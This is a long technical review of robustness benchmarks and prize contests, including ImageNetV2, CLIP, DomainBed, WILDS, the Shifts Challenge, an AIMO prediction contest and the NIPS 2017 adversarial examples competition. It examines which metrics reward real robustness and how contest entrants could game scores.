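Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 whose developers had used some technique meant to improve robustness. Many of these techniques helped with synthetic shifts, but most gave little or no effective robustness on natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. ImageNet-C, a test set of corrupted images, is therefore a poor substitute for new photographs, even if it costs a sponsor less.

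An exception was a method that trains models on heavily distorted copies of their training images, which gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural shifts, and not reliably. With 300 million extra training images, one Google model's shortfall on ImageNetV2 fell from 8.6 points to 7.5, but another model trained on the same images ended up slightly below the line.

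Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of why such a line might appear. Give every image a difficulty and every classifier a single number, s, for its skill, and let the chance of a correct answer depend only on the difference between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

Accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose σ is 1 on both tests, and the mean difficulty is 0 on the old test and 0.5 on the new one. A classifier with skill 1.2 scores 80% on the old test and 69% on the new one. A classifier with skill 1.8 scores 90% and 82%. The second classifier's drop is smaller, 8 points instead of 11, though the two differ only in general skill. Recht and colleagues present this model only as an illustration, but it fits their data, and it suggests that a shrinking gap is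 weak evidence of work on robustness.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern across more than 3,000 models and several kinds of task. They rescaled the accuracies with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and a line then explained 99.6% of the variation between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 among 219 models. For satellite images from later years, where each model was scored on its accuracy in its worst region of the world, a line explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

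The pattern broke down on some shifts, including one that resembles the X-ray example. In a task from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, models had to detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from their training data. Models that were 95% accurate in the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% in the new one. With random noise added to small images, a line explained only 44% of the variation, but this rose to 93% when the researchers gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images. Their theory also predicts that the line can fail when an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features is enough to make ordinary and shifted accuracy move in opposite directions.

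### Models trained on the web

CLIP was the first model to sit far above the line on many of these tests at once. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the class name that best matches it, so researchers can test it on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet, which they call zero-shot use. Radford and colleagues compared it with Noisy Student, the Google model mentioned above, and with a version of CLIP adapted using ImageNet's training images. All figures are percentages.

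| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 80.2 | 84.9 | 74.7 | 68.5 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.9 | 72.3 |
| CLIP, adapted to ImageNet | 85.4 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 66.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points less accurate than Noisy Student on ImageNet but 14 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. Across seven natural shifts, CLIP models reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, which Radford and colleagues equate with about three years of progress, but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted tests. A team that tuned CLIP to win an ordinary ImageNet contest would have lost most of its effective robustness.

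Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that captions did not explain CLIP's robustness. They used CLIP's method to train models on ImageNet images with captions. At a given ImageNet accuracy, these models did roughly as well on the shifted tests as ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. The remaining explanation was CLIP's training data, which could have helped in two ways. CLIP might have learned from varied images to cope with unfamiliar ones, or the web might have contained so many drawings, toys and blurry photographs that the "shifted" tests were no longer unfamiliar.

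Radford and colleagues looked for near-copies of test images in CLIP's training data and found that these copies rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. But they doubted that CLIP had solved the underlying problem. CLIP read handwritten digits with only 88% accuracy, worse than one of the simplest statistical methods applied to the raw pixels, and its training data contained almost no similar images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard models on natural shifts but generally not on the paper's other tests.

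A group in Tübingen has produced the main evidence on both sides of the dispute. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) took LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed every image that resembled a test picture more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test of black-and-white drawings, fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend line for models trained on ImageNet predicted only about 14%, so close resemblance explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

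This filter removed sketches of dogs that looked like the test's sketches of dogs, but it left millions of other drawings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to remove all drawings and other renditions. They labelled thousands of web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on these labels, and used it to select 57 million images that were almost certainly natural photographs. CLIP scored 22% on tests of renditions after training on these images, against 41% after training on a random sample of the same size. On natural photographs, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the two versions scored almost the same, 36.9% and 37.6%.

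The later experiment shows that much of CLIP's apparent robustness on drawings and paintings came from having seen those styles in training. It doesn't settle whether CLIP's robustness on natural photographs also came from having seen similar images. The version trained only on photographs was as far above the line on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet as the version trained on everything. Something in web photographs seems to help with these shifts, perhaps because they too contain plenty of odd angles and cluttered backgrounds. Researchers can't filter those out as neatly as drawings, because it is unclear which photographs would count.

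ImageNet-C has a similar problem. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found web images with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression, and recent models' scores on the old test had levelled off. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and the scores of the 58 models they tested spread out again. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory. A high score on their test is better evidence of robustness than a high score on ImageNet-C, at least until distortions like these become common in training data.

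Developers still report results on the older test sets. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learns from images without labels and beats its predecessor by 10 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ObjectNet. In *IronViT* (2026), two models trained on captioned images, PE-Core and SigLIP2, had the best average zero-shot accuracy across ImageNet and four altered versions. These are raw accuracies, so they don't separate robustness from general capability or from familiarity with the test's style.

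Current general-purpose models also tend to rank the same way on ordinary and shifted tests. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 visual tasks, such as jigsaws and counting points. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the ordinary versions and 80.6% on the shifted ones, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The more accurate models also lost fewer points, which is consistent with one general skill driving both scores, but three models are too few to establish a linear relationship.

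### What a reward would pay for

A prize for the highest accuracy on ImageNetV2 would mostly go to whoever had the best general classifier, a problem that also affects many tests of AI safety. By Recht's formula, a team that raised its accuracy on the original test from 76% to 86% would gain about 11 points on ImageNetV2 without doing any work on robustness. The techniques in Taori's study that were meant to improve robustness typically gained almost nothing on ImageNetV2. The winning system would still be more accurate in new conditions, which is what its users care about. But companies already spend heavily on general capability, so a modest public prize would add little.

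Paying for effective robustness would target the money better, but, as with the gap, a team could raise its score by deliberately getting some of ImageNet's public test images wrong. If a team lowered the adapted CLIP model's ordinary accuracy from 85.4% to 76.2% in this way and kept its accuracy on ImageNetV2 at 75.9%, the model's effective robustness would rise from about 1 point to more than 11. Requiring a minimum ordinary accuracy would limit this, as would measuring ordinary accuracy on a test that entrants had not seen.

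The sponsor would also need a rule about training data, since a test set is shifted only relative to the data a model was trained on. It could require every team to train on the same images. This would make overlap with the test easy to check and stop teams from raising their scores by adding data, but adding data is the approach that has worked best so far. Alternatively, the sponsor could allow any training data and collect the shifted images after entries close. This would keep the test images out of the training data, but models could still have been trained on images in a similar style.

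Before choosing a metric, a sponsor could run existing models on its proposed test and plot their accuracy there against their accuracy on the original test. If the models fall on a line, as on ImageNetV2, raw accuracy on the proposed test mainly measures capability. If they scatter, as with the tissue slides, teams can't win just by raising ordinary accuracy, and a prize for accuracy in the new hospital would reward gains that general progress doesn't already bring.

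## DomainBed, WILDS and the Shifts Challenge

WILDS, the source of the tissue slides, is one of three testbeds that combine data from several environments so that researchers can train a model on some and test it on others. WILDS and an earlier testbed, DomainBed, offer no prizes, but researchers have used them to compare training methods under fixed rules. The third, the Shifts Challenge, ran at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 and paid small prizes for good predictions in a mix of familiar and new conditions.

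DomainBed and WILDS label each training example with the environment it came from. Ordinary training ignores these environment labels, pools all the examples and minimises the average error. Specialised methods use the labels to look for patterns that hold in every training environment, in the hope that they will also hold in a new one.

### Leaving out one environment

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of specialised methods, but had tested them on different data, with different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, built at Facebook to compare such methods on equal terms. DomainBed has seven image datasets, each divided into three or more environments.

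One of the collections, PACS, contains art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeat this with each style left out in turn, and average the four accuracies. With ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 88.1% on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches. Their average was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best previously published method. That older method was slightly ahead on worst-case accuracy, the lowest of the four, with 78.6% against 78.0%. Photographs were hardly a new environment for the models, because they started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

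Ordinary training beat the best published average on all four collections where they made this comparison, by 0.8 to 2 points. This was not a fair fight, since they used a larger network, stronger distortions of the training images and more careful tuning than most earlier work, and they accept that the same improvements might help specialised methods too. So they also ran eight specialised methods under identical conditions, training 45,900 networks in all. Three of the eight come up again in WILDS:

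- Group DRO gives more weight to environments where the model's errors are larger.
- CORAL penalises a model if its internal features have different averages and correlations in different environments.
- IRM looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

Averaged over the seven collections, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than a point.

That result depends on how researchers choose the final model. Every method has settings, such as the strength of a penalty, that affect the model it produces. A developer would normally keep the model that does best on spare data resembling the test data, but here the test environment is supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings per method and compared three rules for choosing among them. All figures are percentages.

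| Rule for choosing the settings | Ordinary training, average | Specialised methods, average | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on spare data from the training environments | 67.0 | 65.5 to 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Best when each training environment in turn is left out | 63.8 | 61.1 to 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Best on spare data from the test environment | 68.9 | 68.2 to 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

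Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits with two labels. The link between a digit's colour and its label changes from one environment to another, so a model that relies on colour fails in the new one. IRM beats ordinary training on this dataset by almost 12 points under the last rule, but under the first rule the two are level and both are close to guessing. The gain under the last rule barely raises IRM's overall average, because IRM does worse than ordinary training on several other datasets.

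A paper could therefore use the last rule without saying so and report a breakthrough, and some papers did not state their rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings, and they don't accept scores under the last rule as a valid benchmark. A prize contest can avoid the problem by hiding the test environment and making each team commit to one model. The problem returns if teams can submit many models and see each score.

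The near-tie may partly reflect the collections themselves. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few, and they suggest hospitals and cities as more realistic environments. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), ordinary training averaged 63.3% across five of the collections, and four specialised methods averaged 60.9% to 63.6%. The paper adds that each collection has only four or six environments, too few to meaningfully compare how methods do in the worst ones. A sponsor that wants to pay for worst-case accuracy needs a testbed with more environments.

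### Hospital slides and satellite images

WILDS has far more environments on most of its ten datasets, including 323 wildlife cameras and over 8,000 software projects. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each field to find shifts that occur in real use. They kept a dataset only if ordinary models did much worse in the new environments, which ruled out several realistic ones, including one on recognising objects seen from cars in different places. The gaps in WILDS therefore show how bad a shift can be, but are little evidence of how often shifts are harmful.

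The slide dataset, Camelyon17, contains about 456,000 small image squares from lymph nodes of breast cancer patients at five hospitals. A model must decide whether each square contains tumour tissue, and the metric is accuracy at a hospital absent from the training data. Ordinary models scored 93.2% on unseen squares from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new hospital. Half the squares contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and the drop erased more than half of the models' advantage over guessing. Earlier research suggests that differences in how hospitals stain tissue are the main cause.

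The 70.3% is an average over repeated training runs that differed only in their random choices, and individual runs typically landed about 6 points away from it. If ten teams each trained this same model once, the best score would probably be about 80% through luck alone, which is a bigger gain than most contests could hope to produce. Organisers could retrain each entry several times and score the average, or test the winning model at another new hospital.

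Miller and colleagues later found a wide spread of scores at the new hospital, which shows that at least some models can close the gap. But a developer can't use that spread to identify those models beforehand, which is the problem DomainBed's selection rules exposed.

The satellite dataset, FMoW, has about 524,000 images from five regions. The model must identify how the land or building in each image is used, choosing from 62 categories. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Models are scored on their accuracy in the region where they do worst, and ordinary models scored 32.3%. In one example, the model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% from Africa, which has far fewer training images. The differences between regions appeared only when Koh and colleagues also tested on later years, so a sponsor that tested new years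 and neglected regions separately would have missed the problem.

Koh and colleagues also improve on the simple gap between familiar and new environments. Suppose a program that counts heads of wheat does worse in North American fields than in the European ones it learned from. The cause might be unfamiliarity, but it might also be that wheat grows more densely there, which makes counting harder for any program. To separate the two, Koh and colleagues train a second model on a mixture that includes some data from the new environment, and test both models on the same new images:

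Gap due to the shift = accuracy of the model trained on the mixture − accuracy of the model trained without the new environment

On the satellite images, the second model scored 48.6%, so the shift lowered the score by 16.3 points. The remaining errors come from the difficulty of the task or the limits of the model, and organisers shouldn't expect a robustness prize to remove them. However, organisers need a lot of labelled data from the new environment to measure the drop this way. For the slides, Koh and colleagues used the simple gap.

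Specialised methods did no better here than in DomainBed. Ordinary training had the highest score on eight of the ten datasets. At the new hospital, CORAL scored 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and Group DRO 68.4%, though with this much random variation the order could easily change. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments, where a model must detect abuse without being misled by mentions of religion, race or other identities. Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. All the groups were present in the training data, some in small numbers, so a method could help just by giving the rare ones more weight, which isn't possible for a hospital that isn't in the data.

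WILDS also offers a compromise between average and worst-case accuracy. In its dataset of product reviews, each reviewer is a separate environment, and Koh and colleagues score a model by its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. That accuracy was 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%. With thousands of reviewers, the lowest accuracy may come from one person who writes strange reviews, and the 10th percentile is less sensitive to such cases.

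WILDS and DomainBed support different ways of choosing a model. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose settings using environments separate from both the training and test ones, and found that this worked as well as or better than using data from the training environments. In DomainBed, held-out data from the training environments worked better than leaving out whole environments. The number of environments may explain the difference, since results on a hundred cameras predict results on another hundred better than results on one cartoon collection predict results on sketches. A sponsor that gives entrants practice environments should therefore give them many.

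### A prize score that includes uncertainty

The Russian technology company Yandex ran the Shifts Challenge with researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, using data mostly from its own services. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, describe the three tasks:

- In the weather task, a system predicts air temperature from 123 measurements and forecasts. The training data covers tropical, dry and mild climates from September to early April, and the new conditions are snowy and polar climates from May to July. The baseline's typical error rose from 1.5 to 2.4 degrees Celsius.
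- In the translation task, a system that has learned from news and parliamentary text translates English Reddit posts, with their slang and bad spelling, into Russian. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, the baseline fell from 30.1 on news to 21.5 on Reddit.
- In the driving task, a system sees five seconds of traffic and predicts where other vehicles will go in the next five. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, and the new ones from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some of them in rain or snow.

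Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge* lists prizes of $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000 for each of three tasks, or $27,000 in all. Teams developed their systems from July to October 2021 on data with answers, some of it shifted. The organisers then released the final test inputs without the answers, and teams had until November 7 to submit predictions. This let teams study the new inputs and adapt their systems to them, which can't always be done with a system in use.

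The organisers wanted to reward systems for signalling when they were likely to be wrong. A self-driving car that does so could slow down or call a remote operator. Each system therefore attached an uncertainty to every prediction. To score it, the organisers replaced its predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked how the average error fell. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. For N predictions, let e₁ be the error on the one the system was most certain about, and e_N the error on the one it was least certain about. The score is then approximately:

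Score = (N × e₁ + (N − 1) × e₂ + … + 1 × e_N) / N²

Confident errors thus count the most. Suppose a system makes four forecasts with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9. It scores (4 + 3 + 2 + 9) / 16 = 1.125 if it was least certain about its worst forecast, and 2.625 if it was most certain about it. A more accurate system with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 scores 1.625 if it was most certain about its worst forecast, which is worse than the first system's 1.125.

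If a system's uncertainties are no better than random ordering, its score is about half its average error. The weather baseline's single models scored 2.32 on the final test, where random ordering would give about 2.33, so their uncertainties were almost useless. A combination of ten such models scored 1.335, against about 2.0 for random ordering. Combining models helps because their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.

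The score is less informative for a sponsor with a particular use in mind, because it averages over every possible amount of human help, from none to total, and adds no penalty for that help. A taxi company whose operators can take over 5% of the time cares only about the errors that remain at 5%. Malinin and colleagues also report a measure at that level, but it did not determine the prizes.

According to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*, 50 participants from 13 countries joined the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals joined the final phase. The translation track had no winner because no entry beat the organisers' baseline.

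The winning weather entry scored 1.141 (lower is better), against 1.335 for the baseline, and the next team was only 1.5% behind. The entry, described in *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021), combined 20 neural networks, each of which predicted both a temperature and the likely spread of its error. The baseline used decision trees, which cannot extend a trend beyond the values in their training data. Bondarenko thinks this explains the win, which is plausible for a test in unfamiliar climates, but the evidence is a toy example. The improvement over the baseline was almost as large on the final test as on the development data, so it was not just a product of tuning.

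The driving track shows how much the choice of metric can matter. A system could predict up to five paths for a vehicle, with a confidence in each. *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the results, and lower is better in every column.

| Team | Prize score | Distance error of the best path | Distance error weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
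| SBteam (first) | 2.57 | 0.53 | 1.85 |
| Alexey & Dmitry (second) | 2.62 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Tseng and colleagues (third) | 8.64 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Organisers' baseline | 10.57 | 0.82 | 1.08 |

On the last measure the order reverses, and the winner does 71% worse than the baseline. This could happen without any gaming. If a car at a junction may turn left or right, a system that predicts both paths with equal confidence has a high weighted error because one of the paths is very wrong. The prize score depended on the probability a system assigned to the true path, which favours predicting both. This seems better for avoiding collisions, although a car that plans for every possible path may brake too often.

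The winner used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict paths and uncertainty together. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (2021) describes the runner-up, which represented each scene as a graph of objects and used a separate network to estimate uncertainty. Tseng and colleagues improved the baseline's image network and trained it directly on distance errors.

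It is harder to say whether the winners were more robust. The final score pooled results from familiar and new conditions, and the averages that Malinin and colleagues published imply that only about a fifth of the driving scenes were from new conditions. A team could therefore have won mainly by predicting Moscow traffic better. Tseng and colleagues' own tests suggest this too, since their changes cut the average distance error by 30% in familiar conditions and 19% in new ones before they combined several models. The organisers could have avoided this doubt by basing the prizes on the new conditions alone.

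The data has remained useful since the contest ended. Malinin and colleagues found that the baseline's uncertainties were no better than chance at detecting whether a driving scene came from new conditions, and *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses the same scenes to test a new way of detecting such shifts. That is a decent return on $18,000 in prizes for the two tracks that had winners, plus the cost of preparing the data, though Yandex had collected much of the data for its own business.

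### Predicting which mathematical answers are fragile

A language model that solves a hard mathematics problem may have reasoned its way to the answer or relied on a resemblance to problems in its training data. Changing the problem's wording or numbers can help to show which. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 NeurIPS competition, uses such changes to test models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest that drew more than 4,000 teams that year. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change, rather than build a more robust model.

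To produce the changed problems in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician turns each problem into a template, for example by replacing the side lengths of a triangle with variables, and writes a short program that computes the answer for any permitted values. The organisers can then generate as many versions as they like and know the right answer to each. They can also rename the variables, move the problem to a different setting, or add typing errors or irrelevant facts. Another change is to remove a necessary premise, so that the right response is to say that the problem has no solution.

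Their proposal gives hand-picked examples of how far accuracy can fall. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, went from 100% to 60% on one problem after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 60% to 30% on another after typing errors. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts each, so a fall from six successes to three could easily be luck. The examples show that fragile answers exist, but not how common they are.

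The organisers planned a public set of 150 problems and a secret set of 30. With at least eight models, the secret set gives about 240 cases. Entrants submit programs, which the organisers run offline on their own computers. The programs may examine each model's internals as well as its answers. The metric is the share of correct predictions, and guessing would score 50%. In early tests on one model, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state reached 58%, and one that used signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning reached 69%, each with a margin of 7 to 10 points.

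The organisers exclude cases where a model sometimes fails on the original problem or where a change has no consistent effect. This makes scoring clearer but the task easier than real auditing, where many cases are borderline. An auditor who has the templates could also run the changed problems and count the failures instead of predicting them. Prediction is worth paying for where nobody can generate the changes in advance, and success on olympiad problems would be only indirect evidence of the ability to predict failures in those cases.

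The prize money is small, at $500 for the best method in each of two tracks, and a sponsor had yet to confirm it when Štefánik and colleagues wrote the proposal. They also offered teams up to 10,000 hours on high-end processors, which even at a dollar an hour would be worth 20 times either prize. University teams may find the computing time more useful, since it supports their research whether or not they win. The schedule put the final ranking on December 1, 2026.

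The four testbeds compare as follows:

| | Source of environments | Metric | Secrecy of the test | Cost of adding environments | Did specialised methods beat ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Existing image collections, two of them artificial | Average accuracy over left-out environments | None; all data is public | Low for software, but someone must collect and label the images | No, by at most a point on average |
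| WILDS | Real hospitals, cameras, regions, users and others | Varies: average, worst case or 10th percentile | None; all data is public | High where experts must label the data, as with tumour slides | Rarely; clearly only on online comments |
| Shifts Challenge | Mostly a company's own services | Area under the error curve, which includes uncertainty | Inputs public in the final weeks, answers secret | High for driving in a new city or for expert translation | Entries beat the baseline in two of three tracks, but without a test of robustness alone |
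| AIMO Interpretability Challenge | Generated changes to mathematics problems | Share of correct predictions about a model | Problems secret; organisers run the entries | Low once a mathematician has written the template | Doesn't apply, since entrants predict failures |

### When the right answers change

Most of these shifts change the inputs but not the correct answers. For example, a tumour is still a tumour when the tissue is stained differently. Researchers call this covariate shift. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes too, as when two hospitals define a disease differently. A model can't learn a new relation from old data unless the old environments give some hint of how the relation varies.

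This problem may have arisen in a contest that the enzyme maker Novozymes sponsored on Kaggle, a data science competition website. Entrants had to predict the temperature at which an enzyme changes state, a measure of its stability, for enzyme families absent from the training data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, say that thousands of participants struggled to develop any effective solution, and they blame a large concept shift between families.

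Their diagnosis rests on a limit that they prove for a model's error in a new environment:

Error in the new environment ≤ error in the familiar ones + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift

Covariate shift is the distance between the old and new inputs, and concept shift is the typical difference between the answers for similar old and new inputs. The multiplier a is larger for a model whose output changes sharply with small changes in input. For the error measure used, b is 1. A developer can therefore reduce the effect of covariate shift by choosing a smoother model, but cannot reduce the effect of concept shift this way.

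Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 of the contest's enzyme families and tested it on the other 120. The limit followed the actual errors fairly closely, and concept shift contributed a large part of the limit.

This explanation of why the entrants failed is plausible but unproven. Chen and Xia trained on the 60 families with the smallest errors in a preliminary run, which would make the other 120 look harder. Their estimate also counts random measurement error as concept shift. And they described each enzyme with only 20 numbers. If two enzymes have the same 20 numbers but differ in some other way that affects stability, the relation between inputs and answers will seem to change between families. Better measurements might then make an impossible prediction problem merely difficult. If so, a sponsor would do better to pay for measurements first.

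A sponsor can check for this problem before it announces a prize. Koh and colleagues considered including in WILDS a dataset from an earlier open contest, in which entrants predicted where proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell. They left it out partly because they couldn't train a model that worked in all the cell types at once, even with data from all of them. If a model trained on data from the new environment still fails there, entrants without that data have little chance. If it succeeds, the task may still be too hard for entrants, because the model may have learned the new relation from the new data. The sponsor should then leave out each of the training environments in turn, as in DomainBed, to see whether the others contain enough information to make predictions in the one left out.

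## The NIPS 2017 contest between attacks and defences

In 2017 Google Brain, an AI research group, ran a contest on adversarial examples for the NeurIPS conference, then called NIPS. Some teams submitted attacks, which are programs that alter images to make classifiers mislabel them. Others submitted defences, which are classifiers meant to label the altered images correctly. The organisers ran every defence against every attack.

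The organisers wanted to fix a problem with how researchers tested defences. The inventor of a defence usually also chose the attacks to test it on, and could easily overlook a stronger one. In a contest, independent teams supply the attacks and want them to succeed. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) consider this kind of test less conclusive than a mathematical proof but a much better simulation of a real attack than an inventor's own tests.

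### Rules and scoring

The contest had three tracks. In the first, an attack succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong answer. In the second, for "targeted" attacks, the classifier had to give the wrong answer the organisers had chosen. The third was for defences. Teams got 1,000 images to practise on, and the organisers kept another 5,000 secret for the final. The photographs showed the same classes of object as ImageNet, so teams could adapt existing classifiers. They had never appeared in a public dataset, so those classifiers had not been trained on them.

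The threat model limited what attackers could change and what they knew. A digital image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one per colour. An attack could change each number by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16, and the organisers drew the limit at random for each batch of 100 images. People rarely notice changes this small. Real attackers needn't respect such a limit, and a 2018 contest on telling birds from bicycles dropped it. The attacks were also black-box, meaning that attackers couldn't see inside the models. Here they couldn't even test images on a defence and see its answers, so they had to fool classifiers they had never encountered.

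The final had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. Each defence earned a point for every altered image it classified correctly. With A attacks and N images:

Score = total points / (A × N)

The organisers scored each defence by its accuracy averaged over the attacks, excluding any attack that crashed or ran out of time on some of the images. The published totals imply that 145 of the 156 attacks counted. They scored each attack by its success rate averaged over the defences.

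After the contest they also computed each defence's worst-case accuracy over these attacks, which played no part in the ranking.

### The average and the worst case

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won the defence track. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) describes its method, in which one network cleans each image before another classifies it. An ordinary denoiser is trained to restore the original pixels, but the classifier can amplify the small remaining errors into a wrong answer. TSAIL instead trained its denoiser to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the original. In the team's own tests against black-box attacks with the largest changes, accuracy was 41.0% with no defence, 55.7% with an ordinary denoiser and 72.2% with one version of the new denoiser. The new denoiser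 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only half a percentage point.

Kurakin and colleagues list the top five defences, the defence with the best worst-case score, and the organisers' best baseline. Scores are percentages.

| Entry | Place | Average over attacks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| Anil Thomas | 3 | 91.5 | 26.7 |
| erko | 4 | 91.2 | 29.2 |
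| Stanford & Suns | 5 | 91.1 | 6.8 |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Organisers' baseline | 56 | 77.3 | 1.9 |

Ranked by worst-case accuracy, the top four entries would finish in reverse order, all behind Moraes's. The two rankings differ so much because the average covers 145 attacks, so an attack that fools a defence on every image lowers its average by at most 0.7 points. A team could therefore gain more by improving one point against all the other attacks than by fixing a complete failure against one. The official winner was 8 points ahead of Moraes's entry on average accuracy but 42 points behind in the worst case. If the final score had given the worst case a weight of one sixth and the average five sixths, Moraes's entry would have beaten the winner.

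This doesn't prove that Moraes had the best method, because no team was trying to maximise the worst-case score. Different defences might have won if the organisers had announced that they would rank entries by it. Even the best entry misclassified nearly half the images under a single attack.

CAAD, a successor contest in 2018, used the stricter measure, which counts an image only if the defence withstands every attack on it. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that the 2017 winner scored 0.04% on this measure in a test with five attacks. The 2017 final was a different test, so the winner might have scored higher there. It can't have scored above 11.8%, its result against the worst attack in the final, because an image that survives every attack also survives that one.

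The formula for attacks had the same weakness. Breaking the best defence completely was worth less than 1% of an attack's score, so attackers had little reason to concentrate on strong defences. An unofficial ranking modelled on PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages, put the fourth-placed non-targeted attack first. The attack's makers took this to mean that it was especially effective against strong defences, and the next year's results support them. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, report winning that contest's non-targeted track with an attack of the same type.

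Teams could enter both an attack and a defence, so they could also raise their scores by tuning one to the other. TSAIL won all three tracks in 2017. Its non-targeted attack fooled its own defence on only 13.6% of images, the attack's lowest success rate against any defence. That may be a coincidence, but Sharma and colleagues openly tuned their defence to their own attack. The attack tended to make classifiers label images "jigsaw puzzle", so they programmed the defence to use its second-ranked label whenever "jigsaw puzzle" ranked first. On the practice images, this raised its accuracy against their attack from 23.8% to 42.0%, and the defence finished third. The change doesn't help against attacks that produce other wrong labels. Organisers can prevent such tuning from raising scores by leaving a team's own attack out of its defence's score.

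### When the attacker can see the defence

About six months after the contest, Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the winning defence against white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see the inside of the model, including the denoiser. They reduced its accuracy to 0% with existing techniques, changing each pixel value by at most 4, the smallest limit in the contest. They could also make the classifier give any wrong answer they chose.

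Liao and colleagues had reported good results against what they called white-box attacks. However, their attackers knew the classifier but not the denoiser in front of it, and the researchers acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be a better name for such attacks.

Supporters of the contest can reply that it never tested white-box attacks. Liao and colleagues argue that attackers of real systems rarely have full access, so protection against black-box attacks is more valuable. Sharma and colleagues accept that the method fails against white-box attacks but say its contest results showed robustness to the black-box attacks that existed at the time.

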